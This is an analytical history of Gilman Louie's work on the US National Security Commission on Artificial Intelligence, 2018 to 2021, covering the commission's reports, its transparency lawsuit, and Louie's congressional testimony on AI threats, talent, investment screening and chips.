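# Gilman Louie's work on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

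## The commission and Louie's place on it, 2018 to 2020

Gilman Louie is an American venture capitalist and was the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment fund set up in 1999 with CIA backing to bring commercial technology to the US intelligence agencies. He was one of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the President on what AI meant for American security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The members first met in March 2019, published an interim report that November and a final report in March 2021, and disbanded in October 2021. They approved their reports as a group, so Louie's individual contribution can only be inferred from his assignment and his public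 statements.

### What Congress asked for

Congress created the commission through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the annual defence policy law, which took effect in August 2018. The commission's central task was to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for national security and defence. Congress also listed ten more specific matters for it to consider. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that campaigns for privacy and open government, reproduced the list in a records request, which is included in the court papers in EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2020).

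Most of the ten items Congress asked the commission to review concern gaining and keeping a lead in AI, including competitiveness, technological advantage, research spending, recruitment and shared data. Two instead concern the risks of military AI, including the law of armed conflict and the danger of escalation, and the ethics of future uses. The items closest to Louie's later work are the second, on how to keep a technological lead, and the third, on international cooperation and competition, "including foreign investments" in AI.

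The law limited the commission to $10 million of Defense Department money and about two years, though Congress later extended the commission's term. Its first report was due in February 2019, a month before the commissioners first met. They delivered the four-page report at the end of July.

### How Louie came to be on it

According to the list that NSCAI published, six congressional committees chose 12 of the commission's 15 members. The armed services, intelligence and commerce committees in each chamber chose two each. Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated two more, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross nominated one, Louie.

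His fellow members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of Google's cloud AI business and the director of Microsoft's research labs, as well as university leaders, government scientists and former officials. Louie was unusual among them in having spent years working between start-ups and intelligence agencies. According to the biography that NSCAI kept on file, he began his career in computer games, designing the Falcon F-16 flight simulator and licensing Tetris from its Soviet developers. He ran In-Q-Tel from 1999 to 2006, during which it invested in more than 80 companies, including Palantir and Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth. In 2006 he co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, a venture firm with investments in cyber security and predictive analytics. He had also advised the Senate intelligence committee on technology and served on an earlier national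 commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies' research programmes.

He was not the only In-Q-Tel man in the room. Chris Darby, its chief executive at the time, held another of the 15 seats.

### Lines of effort

At their first meeting, the commissioners set up five working groups, and each member chose which to join. In May 2019 they merged the five into four, covering AI research, national security applications, the workforce, and "international competitiveness and cooperation". Each group was to meet monthly, assess the problems in its area, and draft recommendations for all 15 members to consider. A staff of about 20 framed the questions, brought in the experts, and ran three projects that cut across the groups, on ethics, data, and partnerships with industry.

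By November 2019 the commission had five of these streams of work, which it called "lines of effort", a phrase from military planning. The fourth working group's subject had in effect split into two, one line on protecting American technology and one on cooperating with other countries. Ethics became a sixth line the following year. According to NSCAI's (2020) notice for a public meeting in July 2020, recommendations came up line by line, and the whole commission then deliberated and voted on whether to include them. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Approves 71 Recommendations to Boost U.S. AI Strategy* describes a meeting at which members approved 71 draft recommendations in one day, grouped under the same lines of effort. A commissioner's line of effort was therefore the subject he worked on most closely, but it gave him no authority over the text.

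James Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for military technology, gave the clearest statement of Louie's assignment when he opened a hearing in March 2021. He introduced Louie as a commissioner on three lines of effort: protecting and building on AI advantages, marshalling global cooperation, and "threat analysis and response actions" (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Langevin did not call him the chair of any of them, though at an earlier hearing he had introduced another commissioner, José-Marie Griffiths, as chair of the workforce team.

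It is harder to say when Louie took up each subject, because the commission did not publish the membership of its 2019 working groups. In July 2019, officials briefed the members on counterintelligence threats at a closed meeting in Cupertino. The commission's press release after the meeting quoted Louie as saying that, while they discussed how to protect national security, they were "continuing discussions with our global partners on how to cooperate" in AI. The remark covers both subjects that Langevin later associated with him, so he was probably already in the fourth working group.

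### The interim report

The commissioners approved their interim report unanimously on 24 October 2019 and released it on 4 November. By then, according to the press release among EPIC's exhibits, they and their staff had received more than 200 classified and unclassified briefings, and the commissioners had held 17 working group meetings and four full sessions. Those figures measure effort but are weaker as evidence for any particular finding, because outsiders could not see what the briefers had said. The commission printed a list of the organisations it consulted and more than 200 notes.

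The main conclusion was that the United States had broad strengths in AI and plenty of strategy documents but was not turning either into specific security advantages. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) gave an example from military purchasing. An application might take two weeks to build, then wait more than six months for permission to share the data it needed, another six months to a year for permission to run on an existing network, and several more months for software updates.

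The commissioners said they were not yet making final recommendations or attaching dollar figures to ranked priorities. They focused on the "narrow" systems then in use and set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning systems able to do all the intellectual work that people can. They also put off any judgment on lethal autonomous weapons.

What they did offer was seven principles and 27 initial judgments. The principles are broad enough that few people in Washington would have objected to them:

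- Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
- Adopting AI for defence and security is urgent.
- Companies and government share responsibility for the country's safety.
- People are still essential, so the country must train talent and attract it from abroad.
- Protection against foreign threats must preserve free inquiry.
- Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
- American use of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

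The fifth was the most relevant to Louie's work. In it, the members accepted that any restriction on technology should be "narrowly tailored" and linked to a specific threat, and admitted that this would be hard to reconcile with real protection.

The judgments divide among the lines of effort as follows.

| Line of effort, November 2019 | Initial judgments | In Louie's assignment, as described in 2021 |
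|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI research and development | 5 | No |
| Apply AI to national security missions | 7 | No |
| Train and recruit AI talent | 7 | No |
| Protect and build upon US technology advantages | 4 | Yes |
| Marshal global AI cooperation | 4 | Yes |

So eight of the 27 fell within his area. The Pentagon's failure to buy from small commercial AI firms came under the second line, although it is the subject on which his background looks most obviously useful, since In-Q-Tel was meant to solve a similar problem for the CIA.

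The commissioners recognized that AI is hard to protect. Much of the code is public, researchers expect open publication, and Chinese and American laboratories constantly exchanged people and money. Hardware was easier to control because about 90 percent of the industry that makes chip-manufacturing equipment was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The commission's first judgment was therefore that the United States should keep using export controls on that equipment, jointly with allies. The members argued that controls by the United States alone would hurt American firms and push research abroad without much affecting what adversaries could buy.

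The commissioners also judged that the older tools were not enough. Export controls traditionally rely on lists of items, which work poorly for software that both hospitals and armies can use. NSCAI suggested paying more attention to who would use a product and for what, but conceded that this takes more officials and more work. On investment, the commissioners cited a rise in Chinese investment in US AI companies, from $1.5 million in one deal in 2010 to $514.6 million across 27 deals in 2017. They wanted the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government panel that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider a permanent structure for AI cases.

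The third judgment was that the country had to stay ahead in AI hardware and that the government needed chips it could trust, since the Defense Department's trusted supply was several generations behind the commercial market. The fourth was that universities needed better defences against espionage directed by foreign governments, though the members also took seriously the complaint that imprecise investigations put people under suspicion because of their ethnic or national origin.

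**Cooperating abroad.** Two of the commission's four judgments in this area were about friendly countries. The commission proposed a network of like-minded countries that would share data, coordinate research and exchange talent, and it warned that allied forces might be unable to operate together if each adopted AI in its own way. It thought cooperation should start with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because agreements on sharing already existed. NATO would be harder because its 29 members were moving at different speeds.

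In another judgment, the members were open to talks with China and Russia on AI safety and nuclear stability, and were considering an agreement that no country would let AI authorise a nuclear launch. They doubted that anyone could verify such a promise but thought the shared understanding might still be worth having. In the last judgment, they called for cooperation with all nations on uses such as cancer treatment and disaster relief.

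These two lines are hard to reconcile, and the commissioners knew it. American companies and universities had told them that if the country cut ties with China, it would lose talent, markets and insight into Chinese research, and could speed up China's own development. Security officials had described theft on a scale that threatened the American lead. In 2019 NSCAI answered that the choice "need not be a binary one", which is reasonable but postpones deciding which ties to cut.

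Threats, the third part of Louie's assignment, were not yet a line of effort. The interim report instead has an introductory section on eight dangers, including the loss of military superiority, faster cyber attacks, disinformation, the erosion of privacy, and accidents with systems fielded too early. Threats seem to have become a separate subject during 2020. When Langevin summarised the commission's work that September, he listed its usual headings and added staying ahead of the threat from AI in adversaries' hands.

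Louie does not appear in the publicity for the interim report. The commission's press releases of October and November 2019 quote Schmidt and two other members, Safra Catz of Oracle and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University. Louie also did not testify when the House examined the interim recommendations on 17 September 2020. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021) lists the witnesses as Schmidt, Work, Griffiths and Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission. Louie's absence from the hearing means little, since most of the proposals then before the House concerned the AI workforce, which Griffiths and Clyburn worked on. He set out his views at length before the same committee in March 2021.

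### The fight over closed meetings

The commission did all of its work up to the interim report in private. Soon after the appointments, the Pentagon declined to comment to Inside Defense, a trade news service, on the commission's membership and plans. The commission did not announce its 2019 working sessions beforehand, and afterwards it published only short press releases, not minutes.

EPIC had two objections, one of them about substance. In *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019), it complained that the commission's four-page July 2019 report had nothing on the risks of AI, humanitarian law or escalation, all of which Congress had asked about. This criticism applied less after November, when the commissioners discussed escalation and accidents and touched on humanitarian law.

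EPIC's other objection was to the commission's procedure, and it won on that point. It had written to the commissioners in February 2019 asking for public hearings and received no substantive reply. In September it demanded the commission's records and access to its meetings. The staff answered the next day that they had forwarded the request for review, and offered to host EPIC for a conversation. On 27 September the group sued in the federal district court in Washington. Its complaint (EPIC, 2019) relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires bodies that advise the government to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available without waiting for a request.

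Government lawyers argued that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC replied that the Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and that Congress had used nearly the same words when it created the commission. In December 2019 the court agreed that the commission had to answer requests for records. The government then argued that the Federal Advisory Committee Act could not apply, because a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. The court rejected that argument in June 2020 and ordered the commission to open its meetings and publish its records.

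The commission held its first live-streamed meeting on 20 July 2020, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). NSCAI later named transparency as one of the two principles that had guided its operations, but it had opened its meetings only after losing in court.

The rulings came late for anyone tracing an individual member's influence, because the commissioners had already settled their principles, their 27 judgments and the division of labour behind closed doors. In January 2020 they were still reviewing a classified annex to the interim report. The open meetings did show that the members were not always unanimous. In October 2020 the staff proposed a more offensive response to AI-driven disinformation, including a new centre to detect and analyse it, and Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S.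 Response to Malign AI* (2020) reports that the idea split the members.

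## The final report of March 2021

The commission released its final report, which was about 750 pages long, on 1 March 2021. Eleven days later Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie presented it to two House subcommittees. Langevin counted more than 100 recommendations, over 50 of them within the remit of the House Armed Services Committee. To make the recommendations easy to act on, the commissioners gave nearly every chapter a "Blueprint for Action" that assigned steps to particular agencies, and they included draft bills and a table of costs in the appendices.

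NSCAI's *The Final Report* has two parts of eight chapters each. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, the armed forces, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical staff in government, and the reliability and lawful use of AI systems. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers a White House strategy, education and immigration, research funding, patents, chips, technology protection, alliances, and related fields such as quantum computing. Judging by subject, Louie's three lines of effort correspond most closely to chapters 1 (threats), 14 (technology protection) and 15 (allies).

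The report's central judgment is about the US government more than about AI. Schmidt told the House that the government was "not organized nor resourced to win the technology competition" with a committed rival, China, and was not ready to defend against attacks that use AI. According to NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the United States was still ahead on the usual measures, but the gap was closing and China had "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on Langevin's subcommittee, went further when she summarised the report at the hearing, saying that China would achieve superiority within a decade unless the United States fixed its organisation and investment by 2025.

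The commissioners had better evidence for the American half of the judgment. Federal research spending had fallen from above 2 percent of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7 percent in 2018, and the government had tightened visas for skilled workers while talking about a competition for talent. The spending figure covers all research, so it is evidence of a general retreat by government but weak evidence about AI in particular. Work referred members of Congress to a classified annex for details of what rival militaries were doing with AI, which outsiders cannot check.

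### "AI-ready by 2025"

Work defined this target for the House as having "the foundation in place for the widespread integration of AI across the force" by 2025, with widespread use to follow. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* describes the same state from the point of view of service members, who would have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they needed to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work set the intelligence agencies the same deadline.

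Work named four ingredients. Leadership had to come from the top, through a steering committee of senior defence and intelligence officials. He also wanted the Pentagon's research chief to co-chair the council that decides which capabilities the services need, so that people who understood the technology had a say before the requirements were fixed. The whole department needed a shared digital system with secure cloud access, data, trained models, software and computing power. FedScoop, a trade news site, explained that this had to come early because without it the Pentagon had little chance of building its planned networks linking sensors and commanders across the services. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's central AI office, would help others get applications into the field without becoming a clearing house for all of them.

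Work's other two ingredients were faster adoption and cooperation with allies. For adoption, he proposed a dedicated fund to carry prototypes into service, commercial products for office work and logistics, and AI development teams inside the combatant commands, which run military operations. The aim of cooperation, as in the interim report, was for allied forces to be able to operate together. The written plan included a more painful step, giving up existing military systems poorly suited to warfare with AI and spending the money on new ones.

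Work also asked the Pentagon to set performance goals for AI readiness by 30 September 2021, the end of the fiscal year and little more than six months after he spoke. In the chapter on warfare, the deadline was the end of the calendar year. The goals mattered because the commission's definition of readiness included no figure, such as a share of units trained or systems connected, so the Pentagon would have to set the standard it would later be measured against.

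Work did not argue separately for the 2025 date in his opening statement. The commissioners probably chose it because they feared that, within the next decade, China could take the lead in AI and American forces could lose their technical advantage. Stephen Lynch, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the other subcommittee, reminded the hearing that China's 2017 plan aimed for leadership by 2030. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* also mentioned Chinese spending meant to make the country an AI leader by 2025. If the United States laid the foundations by 2025, it would have roughly five more years to build on them. The date therefore seems to reflect how long the commissioners thought the country could safely wait, much more than how long they thought the work would take.

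### A technology council under the Vice President

The commission's main proposal for the White House was Technology Competitiveness Council. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) includes a draft executive order that the President could have signed to create it. The Vice President would chair the council, and a new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would run it from day to day. The draft names 16 members:

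- the Vice President and the new assistant
- the secretaries of state, the treasury, defence, commerce, energy and homeland security, and the attorney general
- the budget director and the trade representative
- the President's assistants for national security, science, economic policy and domestic policy
- the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff

The White House already had a National Security Council, a National Economic Council and an Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the new body would not replace any of them. The commissioners complained that each handled part of the subject through its own process. When the results conflicted, only the President or Vice President could reconcile them, which left "endless room for gadflies to run the gaps". For example, limits on chip exports might please defence officials but hurt the companies that economic officials wanted to help.

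Schmidt argued for the council before the House, saying that "there needs to be something at the White House" to monitor the change and drive it. His argument was about who can give orders. He and Work wrote in their letter that "the buck stops with the President" and that AI strategy has to start there. They compared the proposal to the creation of the National Security Council after the Second World War.

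The council would have had little legal power to make decisions. It would have advised the President, written an annual National Technology Strategy, coordinated policy across departments, and worked with the budget director to align spending with the strategy. The draft order barred it from interfering with existing lines of authority and required it to coordinate with the National Security Council on security matters. Its influence would have depended on the Vice President's interest and on the link to the budget. A sceptic could fairly object that the commission was proposing another coordinating body after finding that there were already too many, although none of the existing ones focused solely on technology competition.

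Louie endorsed the proposal in writing. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), which he submitted with the other three witnesses, describes the council in one sentence. The Vice President would lead it, and it would "integrate security, economic, and scientific considerations", develop a technology strategy and oversee its implementation. Louie's own opening statement dealt with other subjects.

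### Finding the people

In the same testimony, the four witnesses called the shortage of technical staff in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the "greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025". NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* described the biggest obstacle as the perception, "too often the reality", that technical people in government could not do meaningful work with modern tools. The witnesses did not think pay was the main cause. The commissioners also rejected leaving all development to contractors, since an agency without its own expertise cannot judge what it is buying.

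The boldest remedy was a US Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university for civilians modelled on the five military academies. It would charge no tuition, and graduates would owe the government five years as civil servants. An independent federal agency would run it with public and private money. Defense One (2021), a defence news site, reported that commissioners had noted interest from Congress. Clyburn acknowledged hearing doubts, including about whether the country needed another academy and how much it would cost.

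The National Reserve Digital Corps was a smaller and quicker idea. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The number comes from the military reserves, whose members serve two days a month plus two weeks a year. Work also described it as a scholarship scheme, with a full university education in return for part-time service. For technologists already working for the government, the commission proposed a Digital Corps in each large agency, with its own rules for training and promotion, as the Army has for its doctors.

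Clyburn's first priority was for the armed forces to create career fields in software development, data science and AI, so that service members who were good programmers could be promoted without giving up programming. She called the lack of such careers "arguably, the single most important issue impeding modernization". She said that many of the military and civilian experts the commission had met at the start had since left government because they could not keep working on AI.

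Stefanik saw that the academy would not produce graduates by the 2025 deadline. Clyburn had said that it would take up to seven years to graduate a first class. Federal News Network reported that the commission expected to enrol 500 students three years after Congress provided the money, and a degree takes about four more years, which accounts for the seven. Even with funding in 2021, the first graduates would have started work in 2028.

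Clyburn answered that other measures could start at once, naming the agency corps, the reserve corps and a larger scholarship-for-service programme. Work said that the military already employed many young people who were excellent coders and wanted above all to join a software team. If the services identified these people and assigned them properly, he said, the 2025 target could be reached before the academy produced anyone. His answer is more convincing, since the commission accepted that part-timers could not substitute for full-time staff. But it relies on Clyburn's career fields, because finding the coders would not help much if they then left for the same reasons as the experts she had described.

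### How the money adds up to $40 billion

The headline figure was $40 billion for AI research, the sum of two recommendations. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* doubles research funding outside defence every year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for the Defense Department, a level that Work said the department should reach by 2025.

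The $40 billion is the yearly spending reached at the end of the increase, though Schmidt and Work's letter makes it sound like a single sum by calling "the $40 billion we recommend" a modest down payment. The recommended civilian spending alone totals $62 billion over the five years.

| Fiscal year | AI research outside defence | National Technology Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
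| 2023 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $20 billion |
| Total | $62 billion | $51 billion |

The commission also proposed the National Technology Foundation, shown in the last column, a new agency to move emerging technologies from the laboratory towards the market. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that part of the AI research money would pass through it. The foundation's budget must include other money too, because in 2023 and 2024 it is larger than the whole AI line. The foundation was to fund other technologies besides AI, so the full request for research was higher than the headline figure. The $40 billion also leaves out $15 billion in grants for chip factories and $8.2 billion for education.

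The commission asked for far less money for new institutions: $40 million to start the academy, $16 million a year for the reserve corps and $2 million a year for the White House council.

MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding* noted that the proposed sixteenfold rise in four years would bring AI funding close to federal spending on biomedical research, a far older and larger field. The commission's table says that yearly increases for chip research should depend on how much money the field could absorb, but it sets no such condition for AI. The commissioners described all their figures as initial estimates, and Congress never came close to providing these amounts. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts non-defence AI research funding at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion proposed for that year.

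### The arms race and autonomous weapons

Critics on the left objected to the report's entire framing. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* argued that the report reinforced a belief, already common among senior officials of both parties, that the United States was in a long struggle with China for global supremacy and risked losing it.

The commissioners openly wanted to compete. "We should embrace the AI competition", Schmidt and Work wrote, and the joint testimony called facing machine-speed attacks without AI of one's own "an invitation to disaster". But they also proposed limits. They wanted to cut ties with China only in selected sectors, and to open two sets of talks with Beijing, one on science and shared problems such as climate change, the other on military risks. They kept the two separate so that political quarrels would not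 disrupt the talks about preventing a war.

This answers the charge of recklessness better than it answers the charge of feeding a race. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners warned that states under pressure from a race might field untested systems, favour designs that react too fast for human oversight, and leave less time to calm a crisis. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* singled out this warning. Yet in the chapter on warfare, the commissioners urged Pentagon leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" in pursuing new technologies, with a deadline four years away. They relied on rigorous testing to reconcile this advice with their warning, but testing is one of the first things to be cut short under a deadline.

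The second dispute was about weapons that select and strike targets without further human action. The commissioners had put off judgment on them in the interim report, but in the final report they opposed a global ban for three reasons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. No one could verify a ban without inspecting the code in other countries' weapons, which no state was likely to allow. And promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mostly restrain the countries that keep their word.

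They also held that such weapons could be lawful if they were properly designed and tested and a human commander authorised their use. In their view, a person must approve an attack on a target or group of targets, but the machine may then complete the remaining steps alone. A weapon in a city would need fresh approval more often than one under the sea. They argued that requiring approval at every step might push commanders towards cruder unguided weapons that would kill more civilians.

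The Next Web (2021) reported critics' objections the day after the release. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* makes the most telling objection, that the commission underplayed the consequences of unpredictability for civilians. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so the person held accountable may not know who or what the weapon will hit. The commissioners reply, in effect, that approving a group of targets is enough if the surroundings are predictable and the system is well tested. The main disagreement is over whether such approval counts as human judgment over the use of force, which better testing would help with but not resolve.

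The commissioners did take a firm position on nuclear weapons, recommending the promise they had only been considering in 2019. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise nuclear use, which was already its policy, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They added that AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. The promises could not be verified, which seems inconsistent with the commissioners' case against a weapons ban. They argued that a state has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs, so even an unverified promise might improve stability. The United States would also give up nothing by making the promise, whereas a ban would take away weapons it wanted. The weak point of the stability argument is that it depends on states believing their rivals. Russia had reportedly once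 built a system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that their government would make the pledge. If both countries refused, the commission proposed an international campaign to condemn them.

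## What Louie argued in public in 2021

Louie was the last of the four commissioners to speak at the House hearing on 12 March 2021. He spent his five minutes on threats, stolen technology and intelligence, and linked them with the claim that America's rivals were trying to "take advantage of the free and open nature of our society". The House Armed Services Committee transcript also contains his answers to members' questions and a long written reply he sent afterwards. On 17 May he returned to several of these subjects in *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021), a Brookings Institution webinar with Schmidt, Clyburn and Senator Joni Ernst.

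Louie also spoke to general audiences, on the AI Today podcast (Cognilytica, *Interview with Gilman Louie*, 2021) and in July on the radio programme On Point (WBUR, *Gilman Louie On The Global AI Warfare And Its Ethical Challenges*). WBUR said the commission's final report had come out "to surprisingly little fanfare".

### Threats to an open society

Louie argued that American society depends on digital systems and that AI lets an enemy attack them cheaply and very quickly. He concluded that the country needed better defences and a way to punish attackers.

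He described four kinds of attack. Rivals were using AI to improve disinformation. They were collecting data on Americans to profile their beliefs, behaviour and even "biological makeup", which could help them manipulate or coerce particular people. They could run botnets, networks of hijacked computers, at machine speed against defences that still kept people "in the loop rather than on the loop". He meant that a person had to approve each response, when people should be supervising machines that responded by themselves. The next step, he said, was to aim disinformation at AI systems, feeding them false inputs so that they did the wrong thing.

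Louie wanted a government task force and a round-the-clock operations centre to counter disinformation. Commissioners had disagreed the previous October about how aggressive the response should be, but Louie presented the idea to Congress without mentioning the dispute. He also did not explain how the centre would distinguish foreign campaigns from Americans' own opinions, an obvious worry given that he was trying to protect the country's openness. He wanted the government to protect personal data by securing its own databases, considering data security when it screened foreign investments, and passing a national data protection law. He also wanted biosecurity to become a top priority, citing the pandemic.

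On cyber attacks, Louie argued for more than defence. "We have to defend forward", he told Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, using the Pentagon's term for disrupting attackers before they reach American networks. He reasoned that attacks cost very little and had almost no consequences, so more would come however strong the defences were. The United States and its allies therefore had to impose greater consequences on the criminals and governments responsible.

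This works best against a government that Washington can identify and hurt. Schmidt, who spoke next, pointed out that the tools were now so widely available that terrorists and other small groups could use them. Such groups are harder to find and have less to lose. Louie also said nothing about escalation, although the commission worried in its report that machines could speed up a crisis.

### Why intelligence had the most to gain

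In March Louie told the House that the commission expected intelligence to benefit from AI more than any other national security mission. At Brookings he gave this as his own opinion and explained it. He described intelligence as "sense making", which involves taking data from many places, working out what it means, and telling someone who can act on it. He said AI could help at every stage, from assigning collection tasks to distributing the results. He also argued that intelligence needed to move faster, because the President's daily briefing follows a 24-hour cycle while cyber attacks and false information spread in real time. Rivals might use AI to mislead American analysts and hide their intentions, he said, so the agencies would need better AI to detect the deception.

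These are good reasons to expect large gains, but they do not show that intelligence would gain *most*. Cyber defence also involves huge amounts of data, machine speed and deception, and Louie did not compare the two. His last reason also raises a problem, because if rivals can feed false inputs to AI systems, an agency that uses AI to make sense of the world gives them another target. Louie's answer, as far as he had one, was to pair the systems with human analysts. He also wanted the agencies to give their science and technology leaders more power and make more use of publicly available information.

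### Talent, at home and from abroad

Langevin asked why keeping foreign talent mattered to national security. Louie replied that China was bad at attracting it, because gifted people go to democracies, where they can follow their own ideas. He said the Chinese therefore knew that they "cannot compete with our top 1 percent when it comes to AI", and their strategy was to apply what Americans discovered. American discovery relied on researchers from all over the world and on open science, the practice of sharing results freely. By this reasoning, the United States would lose its main advantage if it turned foreign researchers away.

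He had three proposals for immigration:

- Expand the O, M and J visas and loosen the criteria, since AI was moving too fast to judge everyone by published work.
- Open a wider route for entrepreneurs, who would create jobs for Americans.
- Give a visa, after screening, to anyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology or another critical field.

Schmidt's testimony supports the proposals better than it supports the premise. He said the commission had studied where the top researchers came from and found that many were Chinese graduate students at American universities. So some of "our top 1 percent" was Chinese talent that America had recruited, and the lead would last only while such people kept coming and staying. Schmidt also said China was already ahead in some parts of quantum technology, which fits poorly with the idea that it only applies other people's discoveries. His examples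 of Chinese strength in AI, including electronic commerce and surveillance, fit that idea much better.

The premise is also the part of Louie's case most likely to go out of date. American visas give Washington leverage over Chinese research only if China's best researchers want to train or work abroad. That leverage weakens as more of them can get good training at home, even if the visas remain valuable to everyone else.

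Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, asked whether immigrants should face a maths and science test, and Louie answered that science and technology should be "one of the testing variables", particularly for the doctorate route. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, challenged this, Louie said that none of the commissioners wanted a general test for immigrants. Schmidt added that the commission had no position on the matter.

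Louie wanted certificates and badges for people already in the armed forces, since "not every field requires the degree". He had made his name in computer games, and said that enlisted personnel already knew all about AI from video games and needed someone to connect the games with their work. This was an enthusiastic claim, because playing against software is rather different from building or testing it.

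He was more persuasive about senior officers. From discussions at the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, he had concluded that many junior officers were leaving because their superiors did not understand what the technology could do. Clyburn's new career fields would not keep those officers if their commanders saw no use for their skills, so Louie wanted to educate senior officers too.

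Grothman also asked whether AI would let the government cut staff. Louie thought the better question was where people would be most productive, because China meant to surpass the United States in AI by 2030 and be able to win any conflict by 2049. Americans needed the skills "to fight in this next arms race", he said. The commission had warned in its report about the pressures of such a race, but Louie assumed one was coming.

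### Was foreign investment screening voluntary?

Louie argued for protecting technology as well as for openness. He said that leading in research is of little use if a rival can steal the results, and that a university or a small company cannot defend itself against a foreign state. The government therefore had to help them with cyber security and information about threats, reform intellectual property law, and work with allies to deter theft. He accepted that it could not protect everything and should concentrate on what was most vital. This focus allowed him to ask Congress to preserve open science and tighten controls in the same hearing, though it left the difficult task of deciding which research is vital.

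He was most specific about investment. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked how much Chinese money was going into American AI start-ups. Louie gave no figure but said that Chinese companies, regional bodies and universities were investing all over the country, some harmlessly and some not. He argued that the government could not judge deals it did not know about. CFIUS, the panel that reviews foreign investments, "still remains fundamentally a voluntary series of regulations", he said. He wanted companies to have to disclose any money they took from China or Russia, directly or indirectly, though he expected most of the deals to be fine.

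He was right about the general rule but left out important exceptions. Steptoe's *New CFIUS Critical Technology Mandatory Filing Rules Increase Importance of Export Controls* explains that CFIUS filings were traditionally voluntary. Congress changed this in 2018. According to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), some foreign investors in businesses with "critical technologies" had to file from 10 November 2018. The 2018 law also required filings for certain deals in which a foreign government had a substantial interest, as the Treasury Department explained when it drafted the permanent rules.

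By the time Louie testified, the test for critical technologies had changed again. Under a Treasury Department rule in force from 15 October 2020, it depended on whether the American business would need government permission to export its technology to the investor. So filing was already compulsory for some of the deals that worried Louie most, including certain state-backed ones. He also exaggerated when he said that Chinese investors faced "almost none" of the regulatory hurdles that Americans faced in China.

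But under the 2020 test, an investment in the maker of an AI product did not trigger the critical-technology requirement if the product needed no export permission. The commission had already found in 2019 that export-control lists worked poorly for software. Louie's other complaint was that the industry had waited years for an official list of critical technologies and was having to guess. These problems make that complaint stronger than his remark about voluntary filing. Johnson described the commission's recommendation more accurately than Louie did, as disclosure for "a broader set of sensitive technologies".

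Louie recognised that this meant more work for start-ups. CFIUS already had a short form, which the Treasury Department expected to be no longer than about five pages. He suggested reviewing the filing requirements for venture capital and relying on start-ups' law firms to explain the rules.

### Chips and the "downpayment"

At Brookings, the institution's president, John Allen, asked Louie what the Biden administration should invest in, and Louie said chips. AI needs enormous amounts of computation, so whoever controls the supply of advanced chips can limit what everyone else does with AI. The United States was about two generations ahead of China in design and software, but it relied on factories abroad, above all those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, 110 miles from the Chinese coast. If China cut off that supply, Americans would lose both consumer electronics and systems that protect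 the country. Louie concluded that the most advanced chips "have to" be made in America.

Louie called for a national strategy led from the White House, much more research, and the $35 billion that Schmidt had proposed earlier in the webinar. He called that money "the downpayment necessary to maintain our technical leadership". Neither man broke the figure down. Schmidt mentioned that TSMC alone planned to invest $100 billion in its next generation of chips, which makes "downpayment" a fair word. A subsidy about a third that size could attract some factories but would not replace Taiwan's chip production.

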